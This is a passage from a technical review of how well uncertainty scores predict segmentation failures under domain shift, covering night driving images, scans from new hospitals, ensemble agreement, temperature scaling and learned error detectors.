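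Ordinary training probably encourages feature collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates it to neural collapse, in which a classifier gives inputs of one class similar or even identical features. This is often useful, since a network that gives a night road the features of a day road will label it correctly. It is harmful when the network gives those features to something that isn't a road.

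Feature collapse can occur in segmentation networks. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) reports that removing one part of its proposed design nearly always led networks to place all their features close to the typical features of road. Segmentation became much worse, but the AUROC could still look acceptable. However, this result is not good evidence that collapse explains an ordinary network's errors at night.

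Constraining the features to prevent collapse may not be enough. DDU does this and still ranked errors worse than chance in the driving simulator. Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of such constraints in networks that recognised rotated handwritten digits. Stronger constraints were clearly associated with better ranking only for MIR, which reconstructs the image from its features (correlation 0.76).

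### Models that are wrong together

Ensemble members trained on the same daytime images can all learn the same misleading cue, such as a bright sky, and then agree on errors. Many also start from the same pre-trained weights, which makes the resulting networks more alike, according to earlier research cited by Cygert and colleagues. In their tests, networks trained from random weights performed poorly, so the researchers varied the architecture and the training augmentations instead.

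Even so, the ensemble's five networks made many of the same errors. After training on GTA, they mislabelled an average of 16.3% of Cityscapes pixels. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been wrong on only about 3% of pixels, but the ensemble was wrong on 13.7%. This comparison is rough because the ensemble averages probabilities instead of counting votes. The ensemble was much better calibrated than its average member, with an ECE of 1.1 points compared with 6.1, so the networks evidently still differed in how confident they were.

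Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023) provide a more direct test in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*. They trained networks to outline bleeds in head CT scans, then altered 47 test scans in various ways. Their ensemble had five networks, each trained on a different subset of the training data. For each predicted bleed, they averaged the confidence over its voxels and measured how well this average separated true detections from false ones.

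| AUROC after alteration | Single network | Ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Noise | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Missing slices | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Skull removed | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Background brightness changed | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| All intensities scaled down | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The scores still worked well on noisy scans, but scaling down the intensities reversed the ranking for all three methods, so false detections tended to have higher confidence than true ones. Training the ensemble's networks on different subsets did not prevent this, presumably because all the subsets used the same brightness scale. Graham and colleagues also ran the networks on scans of other organs, where every detected bleed was false. With every method, the confidences of these false detections overlapped with those of true detections in head scans.

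### Too dark to see, or just unfamiliar?

Night images can be hard to segment for two reasons. In a completely black corner, the image may not show whether a surface is road or pavement, so even a network trained on night images would be uncertain. Under orange street lighting, the pavement may be clear to a person but unfamiliar to a network trained on daytime images. More night training images would help with the second problem, but the first would require a better camera or another sensor.

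In theory, the average entropy of several models should be high in the black corner, and their disagreement should be high on the orange pavement. However, Kahl and colleagues state that average entropy represents ambiguity only for inputs like the training data. If a network was trained on daytime images, its entropy on a night image may not measure the image's ambiguity at all.

Kahl and colleagues tested the distinction between ambiguity and unfamiliarity on segmentation networks trained on images from the game GTA5 and run on Cityscapes street scenes. To create known ambiguity, they took five classes and replaced each label with a second version of the class one third of the time. Disagreement between models was better than average entropy at recognising the unfamiliar images, as the theory predicts. But average entropy was best at finding badly segmented images in the street scenes,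 while disagreement was best in lung scans. Kahl and colleagues suggest that the large ambiguous areas they had created were a major source of failures in the street scenes. In the lung scans, disagreement between models also often picked up the ambiguity that had divided the human annotators.

### Why thresholds do not transfer

A threshold chosen on daytime images depends on the range of scores the network produces for those images. If entropy rises throughout an image, the same threshold flags too many pixels. If the network is confident about large regions it has mislabelled, the threshold flags too few errors.

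A higher error rate can also make a threshold unsuitable. In the inflated-confidence example above, 9% of the unflagged pixels are wrong, compared with 2% by day. The threshold still works for a user who chose it to catch a certain share of errors, but not for one who wanted 98% of the unflagged pixels to be correct.

Setting a new threshold for each image solves only part of the problem. Some and Namboodiri's rule for doing this assumes that only a small share of the pixels is wrong, which is not true of DRN at night. The rule flags 77% of DRN's pixels in Dark Zurich, compared with 29% in Cityscapes.

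## Do uncertainty scores catch failed segmentations of scans from a new hospital?

Medical researchers mostly look for one score per scan, so that the worst segmentations can be reviewed first. A CT or MRI scan can have hundreds of slices, and checking them all by hand takes much of the time the model is meant to save. One badly segmented region can also spoil the measurement the scan is for, such as liver volume.

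The most dependable score so far compares the final outlines from several models. It has ranked failures well on scans from new hospitals, but a threshold chosen at one hospital can cause many more false alarms at others. The score can also miss a failure when the models make the same mistake.

In routine care nobody has drawn a reference outline, so a Dice threshold can't define failure. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) defined it by how much editing an outline needed. Three readers scored each liver outline from 1 (not reasonably editable) to 5 (no edits needed). An outline failed if at least two readers scored it 3 or less, meaning it needed edits on 10% or more of the liver's slices. This definition is close to what a radiology department cares about, but it depends on the reader. The panel failed 3% of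 the scans from the researchers' own cancer centre, while its most experienced radiologist alone would have failed 10%.

### How scans differ between hospitals

Scanners from different makers show the same tissue with different brightness and texture, and hospitals choose their own slice thickness, contrast agents and scanning sequences. Patients also differ between hospitals in age, disease stage and what surgeons have removed or implanted. Annotators follow different conventions when drawing reference outlines, so a model's outlines may match one hospital's reference outlines but not another's, even if the images look alike.

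For their 2025 benchmark in *Medical Image Analysis*, Zenk and colleagues chose public collections of 3D scans that cover several of these differences.

| Structures | Familiar test scans | Shifted test scans | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, MRI | 60 | 390 | Scanner manufacturer |
| Prostate, MRI | 6 | 86 | Hospital and scanning technique |
| Covid-19 lung lesions, CT | 39 | 70 | Hospital |
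| Brain tumours, MRI | 50 | 50 | Low-grade tumours, rare in training |
| Kidney tumours, CT | 122 | 0 | Nothing |

The kidney scans were included because many of them are difficult enough to cause failures even without domain shift. A sixth dataset contains small two-dimensional brain images with artificial corruptions.

### Comparing outlines instead of averaging voxels

Averaging voxel uncertainties tends to penalise large objects. Pairwise Dice avoids this by ignoring the probabilities. Each of $M$ models produces a finished mask $A_i$, and the score is the mean Dice over all pairs of masks:

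$$\text{pairwise Dice} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{2\,|A_i\cap A_j|}{|A_i|+|A_j|}$$

Given the same row of pixels, one model might mark pixels 1 to 8 as tumour, another 3 to 10, and a third only 1 to 4.

| Pair | Pixels in each mask | Shared pixels | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 8 and 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| First and third | 8 and 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Second and third | 8 and 4 | 2 | 0.33 |

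The pairwise Dice is the mean of these, 0.58, which is worryingly low. If the tumour were much larger and all three masks also contained the same 100 extra pixels, the models would still disagree about the same eight pixels, so averaging the disagreement over an image of fixed size would give the same result. But the pairwise Dice would rise to 0.975, because eight disputed pixels are a small fraction of a tumour of more than 100 pixels.

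Zenk and colleagues trained five U-Nets for each ensemble and compared pairwise Dice with several other scores. The table shows the AURC, where lower is better, and the rank correlation between each score and the true Dice, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

| | AURC, mean entropy | AURC, pairwise Dice | Correlation, mean entropy | Correlation, pairwise Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.138 | 0.118 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
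| Prostate | 0.234 | 0.230 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Covid-19 lesions | 0.331 | 0.240 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Brain tumours | 0.166 | 0.105 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Kidney tumours | 0.143 | 0.084 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

AURC normally reflects both accuracy and ranking, but here mean entropy and pairwise Dice are computed for the same ensemble's segmentations, so their AURCs differ only because of ranking. On the kidney scans, mean entropy had no relation to segmentation quality. It performed nearly as well as pairwise Dice only on the prostate scans. Many of the shifted prostate scans show a coil in the rectum, which no training scan showed, and the resulting failures were so severe that even a crude average could probably detect them.

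Each AURC covers familiar and shifted scans together, so a score could do well partly because it differs between hospitals. That can't explain pairwise Dice's large advantage on kidney tumours, where there is no shift.

The ranking of methods hardly changed when Zenk and colleagues measured failure by the distance between the predicted and true surfaces instead of by Dice, which suggests that measuring failure by Dice had not given pairwise Dice an unfair advantage. Applying pairwise Dice to repeated dropout passes through a single network came a close second in the main comparison, with an AURC of 0.128 on heart scans (ten passes) and 0.089 on kidney tumours (five passes). A hospital that can't train five networks could reasonably use this method instead.

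The methods that learn what a failure looks like were less consistent. One trains a separate network to predict the Dice score from a scan and its segmentation. It was often third best but did poorly on the Covid-19 and prostate scans. The prostate collection has only 26 training scans, perhaps too few to learn from. Another method measures how far a scan's features lie from those of the training scans. It was best at recognising shifted scans on most datasets, but not among the best at finding bad segmentations.

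### A liver model in clinical use

Bennett and colleagues tested agreement under conditions closer to ordinary hospital work. Their model, an nnU-Net trained on 2,840 CT scans, was already in use at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. It combines the predictions of five networks for every scan, so measuring their agreement takes almost no extra computation.

Thresholds were chosen on 400 patients, and the scores were then tested on 400 others from the same centre and on 100 patients from 69 outside sites in seven countries. The outside scans came from 31 scanner models, compared with 10 in the internal test. The outside scans also had thinner slices (a median of 2 mm instead of 3) and came from younger patients (a median age of 58 instead of 66).

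Bennett and colleagues also introduced pairwise surface Dice, a variant that measures the share of surface points on two outlines that lie within 2 mm of the other outline's surface. Ordinary Dice is not very sensitive for an organ as large as the liver. If one network outlines all of a 1,500 ml liver and another misses 60 ml of it, their Dice is still 0.98.

| Score | AUROC, internal | AUROC, external | Specificity, internal | Specificity, external | Failures caught, internal | Failures caught, external |
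|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 5 |
| Voxel-level ensemble uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 5 |
| Pairwise Dice | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 11 of 13 | 5 of 5 |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 5 |

Specificity is the share of good segmentations that a score leaves unflagged. The energy score didn't help here, although it is computed from the network's raw class scores and so keeps information about their overall size that softmax discards.

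The last three scores use the same five networks. Comparing the networks' outlines worked better on the internal scans than combining their uncertainty voxel by voxel. The benchmark by Zenk and colleagues had a similar result.

### Thresholds that no longer fit

At the outside sites, surface Dice still ranked failures above good segmentations perfectly or almost perfectly, but its threshold produced more false alarms. It wrongly flagged about 22 of 95 good segmentations (23%) in the external test, compared with about 46 of 387 (12%) in the internal test. If the true false-alarm rate were the same in both groups, a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time.

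The threshold flags any scan where the networks' average surface agreement is below 99.67%, so even slight disagreement is enough. A radiologist would have had to review 27 of the 100 outside scans to find the five failures.

The softmax score was much worse. Its threshold flagged nearly half of the good outside segmentations and missed three of the five failures. Ordinary pairwise Dice had almost the same specificity in both groups. Surface Dice had fewer false alarms inside the hospital, but this advantage nearly disappeared outside.

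Some of the false alarms may have occurred because the thresholds were chosen using a stricter definition of failure than the one used in the tests. A single radiologist labelled the 400 scans used to choose the thresholds, and judged the segmentation a failure in 13% of them. In the tests, a segmentation counted as a failure only if most of the three-reader panel judged it one, so the thresholds would also have flagged some scans that only this radiologist considered failures. This can explain a high false-alarm rate in both tests, but probably not much of the rise from the internal to the external test, because the radiologist found similar failure rates in the two sets of scans (10% and 12%).

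A threshold can also flag too few scans. In *A Hybrid Transformer-Convolutional Neural Network for Segmentation of Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, Tran, Desser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to outline brain bleeds on CT scans from a clinical trial. They scored uncertainty by altering each scan several times and measuring how much the segmented volume changed.

The score flagged 7 of 396 scans (1.8%) at Yale and 24 of 943 (2.5%) in Berlin and Hamburg. The flagged scans had worse segmentations. But the share of flagged scans rose by less than one percentage point in the German hospitals, even though the median Dice for the bleeds fell from 0.93 at Yale to 0.86 there. A score based only on volume also can't detect when a segmentation moves to the wrong place without changing size.

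### What 18 failures can establish

The liver study had only 13 internal and 5 external failures, so its perfect detection rates are much less certain than its false-alarm rates. A score that misses 45% of failures would still catch five out of five about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). The external result is therefore compatible, at 95% one-sided confidence, with missing up to about 45% of such failures. For the 13 internal failures, the limit is about 21%.

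Bennett and colleagues report 95% intervals of 1.00 to 1.00 for these detection rates, which makes the rates look more certain than they are. They calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the scans. If a score caught every failure in the original sample, it also catches every failure in each resample, so the method can't show any uncertainty. For the same reason, the rise in the AUROC of pairwise Dice from 0.91 to 1.00 is no evidence that the score works better outside the hospital.

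The model also performed well on the external scans. Readers rated its outlines an average of 4.47 points on internal scans and 4.49 on external ones. The failures occurred in patients with conditions also seen at the model's original hospital. The most common failure was cutting short an enlarged left lobe of the liver. Others occurred in patients with several cysts or metastases, a distended stomach, or a portal vein that doctors had deliberately blocked.

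The study is therefore good evidence that agreement can still detect anatomical failures after a change of scanner and protocol that does little harm to segmentation quality. It is much weaker evidence that agreement can detect failures caused by a new scanner or protocol. Zenk and colleagues' heart and prostate scans are a better test of that, because segmentation quality fell on them.

### Is disagreement always better than one model's confidence?

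An early study, *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2022), gave less favourable results for disagreement between models. The researchers trained networks on Dutch microscope slides to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, then tested them on slides from a Swedish hospital. The networks classified small image patches as tumour or healthy, so there were no outlines to compare.

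| AUROC for wrong patches | Dutch slides | Swedish slides |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score of one network | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Average softmax score of five networks | 0.818 | 0.791 |
| Mutual information between five networks | 0.828 | 0.769 |

Mutual information, which measures the networks' disagreement, was the best score on the Dutch slides but did worse than the plain softmax score on the Swedish ones. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues concluded that a simple transformation of the softmax score is an appealing alternative to methods that need more computation. The uncertainty scores were slightly worse on the Swedish slides, even though the networks were about as accurate there (91.8%) as on the Dutch slides (91.4%).

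At least one of the AUROCs that Pocevičiūtė and colleagues report for the Swedish slides is probably wrong. With two classes, the entropy of the average prediction must rank patches in the same order as the average softmax score, so the two AUROCs should be identical. Both are 0.818 on the Dutch slides, but on the Swedish slides they are 0.766 for entropy and 0.791 for the average softmax score. The figure for mutual information may also be wrong.

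Performance fell more with a rare type of tumour than with the change of hospital. The five networks' average score had an AUROC of 0.842 for the common ductal type, but 0.678 for lobular carcinoma, which accounts for about 10% of breast cancers. Accuracy was also lower for lobular carcinoma (82% instead of 94%). The lobular sample came from only 14 slides with tumour, but the gap is a reason to check rare diseases separately, since a score that works well on a new hospital's typical patients can work poorly on its unusual ones.

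More recent results on brain tumours also vary by setting. Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, looked for a way to get the benefit of an ensemble from one network. Their method rests on the mean and standard deviation of each of the network's feature channels over a scan, which reflect brightness, contrast and other aspects of image style. It proceeds as follows:

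1. The network segments the scan as usual.
2. In every feature channel, the method replaces the scan's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ with the values $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ from a training scan:

$$\tilde F = \sigma'\,\frac{F-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu'$$

3. The network produces a new segmentation from the altered features.
4. After repeating this with four training scans, the method averages the Dice between the new segmentations and the original. A low average marks the scan for review.

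For example, a feature value of 7 is one standard deviation above the mean in a channel with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Rescaling the channel to match a training scan with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 changes the value to 13. If the tumour outline changes a lot after this rescaling, it depends on image style, which may differ at another hospital.

Le and colleagues tested the method within and between two MRI collections, BraTS and UTSW (from the University of Texas Southwestern). The AUROCs below measure how well the method finds the worst 20% of segmentations in each setting. The arrow points from the training collection to the test collection.

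| | BraTS → BraTS | BraTS → UTSW | UTSW → BraTS | UTSW → UTSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 0.871 | 0.807 | 0.760 | 0.905 |
| Disagreement, three networks | 0.930 | 0.899 | 0.808 | 0.852 |
| Swapped features, one network | 0.932 | 0.893 | 0.842 | 0.826 |
| Swapped features and entropy | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.826 | 0.920 |

In the largest test, from BraTS to UTSW with 357 patients, the ensemble was clearly better than entropy (95% intervals of 0.87 to 0.92 and 0.76 to 0.84, respectively), and swapping features did about as well as the ensemble. The other settings have fewer patients, so differences there are less certain. Within UTSW, entropy scored higher than the ensemble, a modest exception to the rule that comparing masks works better, though their intervals overlap.

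Combining swapped features with entropy gave the best average, 0.891 compared with 0.872 for the ensemble. But Le and colleagues chose this combination using the same benchmark and say that it needs independent validation. They also note that the feature statistics contain information about the disease as well as the scanner. A simple classifier could predict a tumour's grade from them with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Swapping these statistics may therefore also change how the network represents the tumour.

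Defining failure as the worst 20% of segmentations also means that the quality cutoff differs between settings, and some of these "failures" may be clinically acceptable.

### How independent does the second model have to be?

A hospital that buys a single finished model could train another one to check it. Gupta and Singla (2026), in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, tried this on colonoscopy images. They trained a small model, YOLOv8n-Seg, on one public dataset to outline polyps and tested it on 1,223 images from four others. They counted a segmentation as failed if its Dice against the ground-truth mask was below 0.5, and used the Dice between the model's mask and a second model's mask as the warning signal.

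Three of the four second models were trained on the same dataset as the first. One had the same architecture as the first model but a different random initialization, and the other two were a transformer (SegFormer-B0) and a convolutional network (UNet++). The fourth, MedSAM, is a medical version of the Segment Anything Model and needs a box around the object, which Gupta and Singla derived from the first model's mask.

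In three quarters of the failures, the first model found no polyp. These failures were easy to detect because every test image contains a polyp, so an empty mask is always wrong. The table therefore also gives AUROCs that exclude images where a mask was empty.

In the last row, the AUROC follows from the counts: 177 of the 236 failures had empty masks, and none of the successes did.

| Signal | AUROC, all images | AUROC, no empty masks |
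|---|---|---|
| Agreement with SegFormer-B0 | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| Agreement with UNet++ | 0.938 | – |
| Agreement with the same architecture | 0.923 | 0.783 |
| Agreement with MedSAM | 0.863 | – |
| Roundness of the mask | 0.927 | 0.709 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.905 | 0.621 |
| Whether the mask is empty | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Checking for an empty mask does slightly better than MedSAM and needs no second model. MedSAM's design differs most from the first model's, but its box comes from the first model's output, so if that model outlines the wrong patch of tissue, MedSAM searches the same patch. Gupta and Singla conclude that the second model's output has to be independent of the first and that a different architecture helps further.

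The restricted results support using a different architecture for the second model, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The second models produced empty segmentations for different images, so the 0.876 comes from 1,046 images and the 0.783 from 975, with only 59 and 47 failures respectively. The advantage of SegFormer-B0 over test-time augmentation is better supported, since both figures come from the same 1,046 images.

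Gupta and Singla don't report AUROCs for images from the training dataset, so their study can't show how much the change of hospital lowered the AUROC. It does show that agreement can be useful on outside images. When they used the second model with the same architecture, rejecting the half of the images with the lowest agreement raised the mean Dice from 0.731 to 0.911.

### When the models agree on a mistake

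The agreement score depends on a rule for empty masks, because the Dice of two empty masks is zero divided by zero. Gupta and Singla set it to 0, so an image gets the lowest possible score when both models find nothing. The same-architecture pair found nothing on 130 images, all of them failures. Le and colleagues set it to 1, which would have given those 130 images the highest possible score. But a rule that treats two empty masks as a failure would also flag every colonoscopy image without a polyp on which both models correctly find nothing.

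Models can also agree on a wrong outline. In one of Zenk and colleagues' kidney scans, the ensemble outlined tissue beyond the kidneys and an additional kidney. The five networks agreed on the error, so pairwise Dice didn't reveal it. In one of the polyp images, the first model and SegFormer-B0 had an agreement of 0.793, although the first model's true Dice was only 0.467. Networks trained on the same data often share errors, and using a different architecture doesn't always prevent this.

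Networks that share a weakness don't always agree, however. In one corrupted brain image, all the networks appeared to rely on brightness and failed when it drifted across the image. But their segmentations differed, so the low pairwise Dice still revealed the failure.

Agreement between networks also doesn't reveal differences in how hospitals define a lesion. In one of the Covid-19 collections, the reference outlines seem to follow a slightly different convention from the training outlines. The networks found most of the lesions in an example scan, but their true Dice was low and quite different from their pairwise Dice. If a hospital's radiologists include tissue that the training annotators left out, five networks can agree closely even though all their outlines need editing.

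## What can be done to restore failure prediction under shift?

No remedy tested so far restores failure prediction in every new domain. The largest gains have come from training the network on a broader range of images, either unlabelled ones from the new domain or more varied labelled ones. Remedies that use only the original training data take less effort but help less reliably. A team needs some labelled images from the new domain to check whether its chosen remedy worked.

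A team can combine any of these with a better backbone or decoder, predictions at several image scales, or, for scans, pairwise Dice.

### Correcting confidence with source images only

Temperature scaling divides all of a pixel's class scores by the same number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Engineers choose $T$ using labelled images that the network didn't train on, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence. The predicted label stays the same, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which class scores highest.

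A single temperature can correct general overconfidence, but it does little to help find errors. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the higher score $z_{(1)}$ and the lower score $z_{(2)}$:

$$p_{(1)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{(1)}-z_{(2)})/T}}$$

The pixel with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature, so the AUROC can't change.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can reorder some pixels by confidence. Class scores of 3, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.91, and scores of 10, 7.8 and 0 give 0.90. At a temperature of 2, the confidences become 0.69 and 0.75. The order reverses because raising the temperature shifts probability to both of the first pixel's competing classes, but almost entirely to one of the second pixel's. No temperature can reverse the order of two pixels if one has a larger lead over its nearest competing class,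 its next nearest, and so on. A misclassified pixel whose predicted class is far ahead of every other class therefore remains among the most confident.

Local temperature scaling gives each pixel $i$ its own temperature $T_i$, which a small additional network predicts from the image and the class scores:

$$p_k^{(i)} = \frac{e^{z_k^{(i)}/T_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j^{(i)}/T_i}}$$

This can change the order of pixels by confidence, even with two classes. If two pixels both have a confidence of 0.98 and the additional network gives them temperatures of 1 and 3, their confidences become 0.98 and 0.79, but their predicted labels don't change.

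De Jorge and colleagues fitted both methods on held-out Cityscapes images and tested them on IDD and ACDC. A single temperature worked best on Cityscapes but barely improved calibration elsewhere. Local temperatures were clearly better on the shifted images, especially on ACDC, where they also sharply improved the ranking of errors, measured by PRR. For some networks, local temperatures learned from Cityscapes gave better calibration on ACDC than a single temperature fitted to ACDC itself.

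It is unclear why a network trained only on fair-weather daytime streets would produce good temperatures for snow or darkness. De Jorge and colleagues found that it gave higher temperatures to shifted images. On ACDC, a version that received only the image tended to do better than one that received only the class scores, while on Cityscapes the class scores were more useful. The additional network may therefore be responding to unfamiliar appearance, but its training doesn't ensure that it will change the temperature in the right direction. The ranking didn't improve noticeably on IDD. ACDC combines night with fog, rain and snow, so the gain at night alone could be smaller.

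They also tried grouping the calibration images into 16 clusters by their features, fitting a temperature to each cluster, and giving each new image the temperature of its nearest cluster. When the clusters contained only Cityscapes images, this barely improved calibration on shifted images because none of the clusters resembled them. It worked well when the clusters included images from all three datasets, but that requires labelled images from the new domain, and a team that has those also has other options.

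### Networks trained to find errors

Another approach is to train a second network on examples of the segmentation network's mistakes. *FSNet* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) gives this error detector the image, along with the segmentation network's class scores, predicted labels, top probability, entropy and internal features. The segmentation network first trains alone until it converges. Both networks then train together, and the detector learns to mark the pixels where the predicted label differs from the ground truth.

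Rahman and colleagues trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD100K and Mapillary, two collections of more varied street images. These are the AUROCs for errors made by DeepLabV2, a convolutional segmentation network, averaged over the classes.

| | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.923 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Separately trained detector | 0.929 | 0.755 | 0.750 |
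| FSNet | 0.940 | 0.869 | 0.890 |

The separately trained detector lost at least as much detection accuracy under the shift as the softmax score did. It was slightly better than softmax on Cityscapes but four points worse on Mapillary. FSNet lost much less, and its advantage over softmax grew from under two points to about ten.

Rahman and colleagues attribute FSNet's advantage partly to the segmentation network's internal features. But removing those features changed the AUROC on BDD100K by less than 0.1 points for DeepLabV2, though it lowered it by about five points for FCN8, an older network. Training on a fifth of the images, or with a simpler detector, lowered DeepLabV2's AUROC on BDD100K by only about two points, so neither the amount of data nor the detector's design can explain most of the gap to the separate detector. Training the two networks together may help, but the experiments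 don't isolate its effect.

The segmentation networks were also weak. DeepLabV2 had an mIoU of only 33% on Cityscapes, while the ResNet-50 network that de Jorge and colleagues tested had 76.5%. A more accurate network makes fewer errors, and those are probably harder to detect, so FSNet's gains may not carry over to it.

Sun, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *See Yourself in Others*, used other vision tasks to help find segmentation errors. Besides segmenting the image, their system estimates the distance to each point and the direction that each surface faces. A depth network might be uncertain around an object that the segmentation network has confidently mislabelled. An additional network then chooses a weight $w_t$ for each task's uncertainty $u_t$ at each pixel, and the predicted error is their weighted sum:

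$$\hat e = \sum_t w_t\,u_t$$

Sun and colleagues trained this network on Cityscapes and tested it on artificial fog, on WildDash (a collection of difficult driving scenes from many places) and on the night images of Dark Zurich. The table compares entropy alone with the combined score. Correlation here means the agreement between predicted and actual error size across the pixels.

| | Cityscapes | Artificial fog | WildDash | Dark Zurich |
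|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPR-Error, entropy alone | 0.444 | 0.520 | 0.625 | 0.830 |
| AUPR-Error, combined | 0.618 | 0.565 | 0.630 | 0.867 |
| Correlation, entropy alone | 0.572 | 0.619 | 0.508 | 0.578 |
| Correlation, combined | 0.681 | 0.628 | 0.520 | 0.544 |

AUPR-Error is high at night partly because the error rate is higher, so the two scores are best compared on the same dataset. The combined score's advantage over entropy alone in AUPR-Error shrinks from 0.174 on Cityscapes to 0.037 at night and almost nothing on WildDash. Its correlation at night is lower than that of entropy alone.

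Sun and colleagues conclude that the improvement generalises to more complex scenes whichever uncertainty score they start from. At night, however, the method did not improve the correlation for entropy, and it narrowly failed to do so for a score based on the margin between the two leading classes. It did improve dropout, but dropout was such a poor score at night that its correlation still reached only 0.10.

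Learned detectors are affected by the same shift as the networks they check. The depth and surface networks also have to work in the dark, but the weights come from daytime images. The approach makes most sense for a vehicle that already runs the other networks, since otherwise it adds all of their computation.

### Predicting the quality of a segment or a frame

A model can predict how well a whole segment matches the ground truth, rather than scoring each pixel separately. Rottmann and colleagues average entropy and similar scores over each predicted segment, separately for its edge and its interior, and add features such as its size. A simple regression then predicts the segment's IoU from these features. The separate averages help because uncertainty is normal along an edge, but in the middle of a car it may mean that the car isn't there.

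The regression takes very little computation, but it learns how uncertainty usually relates to IoU in daytime images. If night raises the entropy inside correctly segmented roads, the regression will predict a low IoU for them. Because it has few coefficients, refitting it with a modest number of labelled night images might be enough. In Rottmann and colleagues' tests, the stronger network produced about 90 segments per Cityscapes image, so even 50 similar images would supply about 4,500 examples, though segments from the same image aren't independent. Refitting wouldn't help with missed objects, because they have no predicted segment.

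Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, predict how well the network has segmented each frame as a whole. They insert dropout after every convolutional layer of a finished network and run it five times on the frame. At each pixel, they count the votes $v_c$ that each class receives in $n$ runs and calculate

$$u = 1 - \frac{e^{v_{\max}/n}}{\sum_{c:\,v_c>0} e^{v_c/n}}$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the number of votes for the most common class. The mean of $u$ over all pixels is the frame's uncertainty. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the car can warn the driver, slow down or switch to a safe state.

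The value of $u$ is 0 when all five votes are for road, 0.35 when one is for pavement, and 0.45 when two are. Vogt and colleagues wanted a formula that would soften small disagreements and amplify large ones, but with five runs the first dissenting vote has by far the largest effect.

They trained one network on daytime images and another on clear-weather images from BDD10K, a labelled set of varied driving scenes, then compared each frame's uncertainty with its actual error.

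| Training images | Test images | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | 0.68 |
| Day | Dawn | 0.68 |
| Day | Night | 0.77 |
| Clear weather | Clear weather | 0.74 |
| Clear weather | Rain | 0.71 |
| Clear weather | Snow | 0.66 |

The score ranks frames about as well after these shifts as before them. Its correlation is higher at night than by day, but the score may not work better in the dark, because rank correlations tend to rise when the images vary more in difficulty. The score applies to the whole frame, so the car can't use it to identify which part of the image to distrust.

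A correlation of 0.77 doesn't guarantee performance on an individual frame, although Vogt and colleagues write that their approach guarantees the expected performance. They also infer from correlations below 1 that the method tends to underestimate errors, which a rank correlation can't show because it would be the same if every estimate were doubled.

To reduce computation, they also tried one dropout run per video frame, comparing the outputs of successive frames. Three frames then need three runs instead of nine. Moderate dropout barely changed the segmentation error, so the same run could also supply the segmentation. However, movement in the scene also raises the uncertainty. Going from three to nine frames almost doubled it, from 0.033 to 0.065, and lower frame rates raised it further. Since the test videos had no labels, the experiment doesn't show how well this score tracks errors.

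### Editing night images to look like day

One option is to edit the test image and leave the network unchanged. *Test-Time Modification* (Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano, 2025) uses general image-editing models to make each test image more like the training images. For driving scenes, it prompts the editor to show a bright, dry day and keep every object in its original place. The segmentation network then processes both the original and the edited image, and the method averages the two sets of class probabilities. The method requires no retraining and no other images from the new domain.

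The table gives the mean mIoU of five networks trained on Cityscapes, before and after editing with either of two image editors.

| | No editing | Flux.1 Kontext Max | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Zurich | 28.6% | 45.0% | 46.3% |
| ACDC | 50.4% | 58.8% | 61.4% |
| BDD100K | 51.8% | 54.2% | 51.7% |

The weakest network gained the most at night, when Qwen-Image-Edit raised its mIoU from 19.8% to 44.8%. On BDD100K, which includes many ordinary daytime scenes, the same editor lowered the strongest network's mIoU from 58% to 55%. A car would therefore also need a way to decide when to edit an image.

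Better segmentation doesn't necessarily improve failure prediction. Suppose a network makes 50 errors in an image and its uncertainty score flags 40 of them. If editing corrects 35 of the flagged errors and none of the others, 15 errors remain, and the score flags 5 of them. Recall falls from 80% to 33%, although 10 errors go undetected in both cases. A user would still prefer the edited version but could no longer rely on the flags to find most of the remaining errors.

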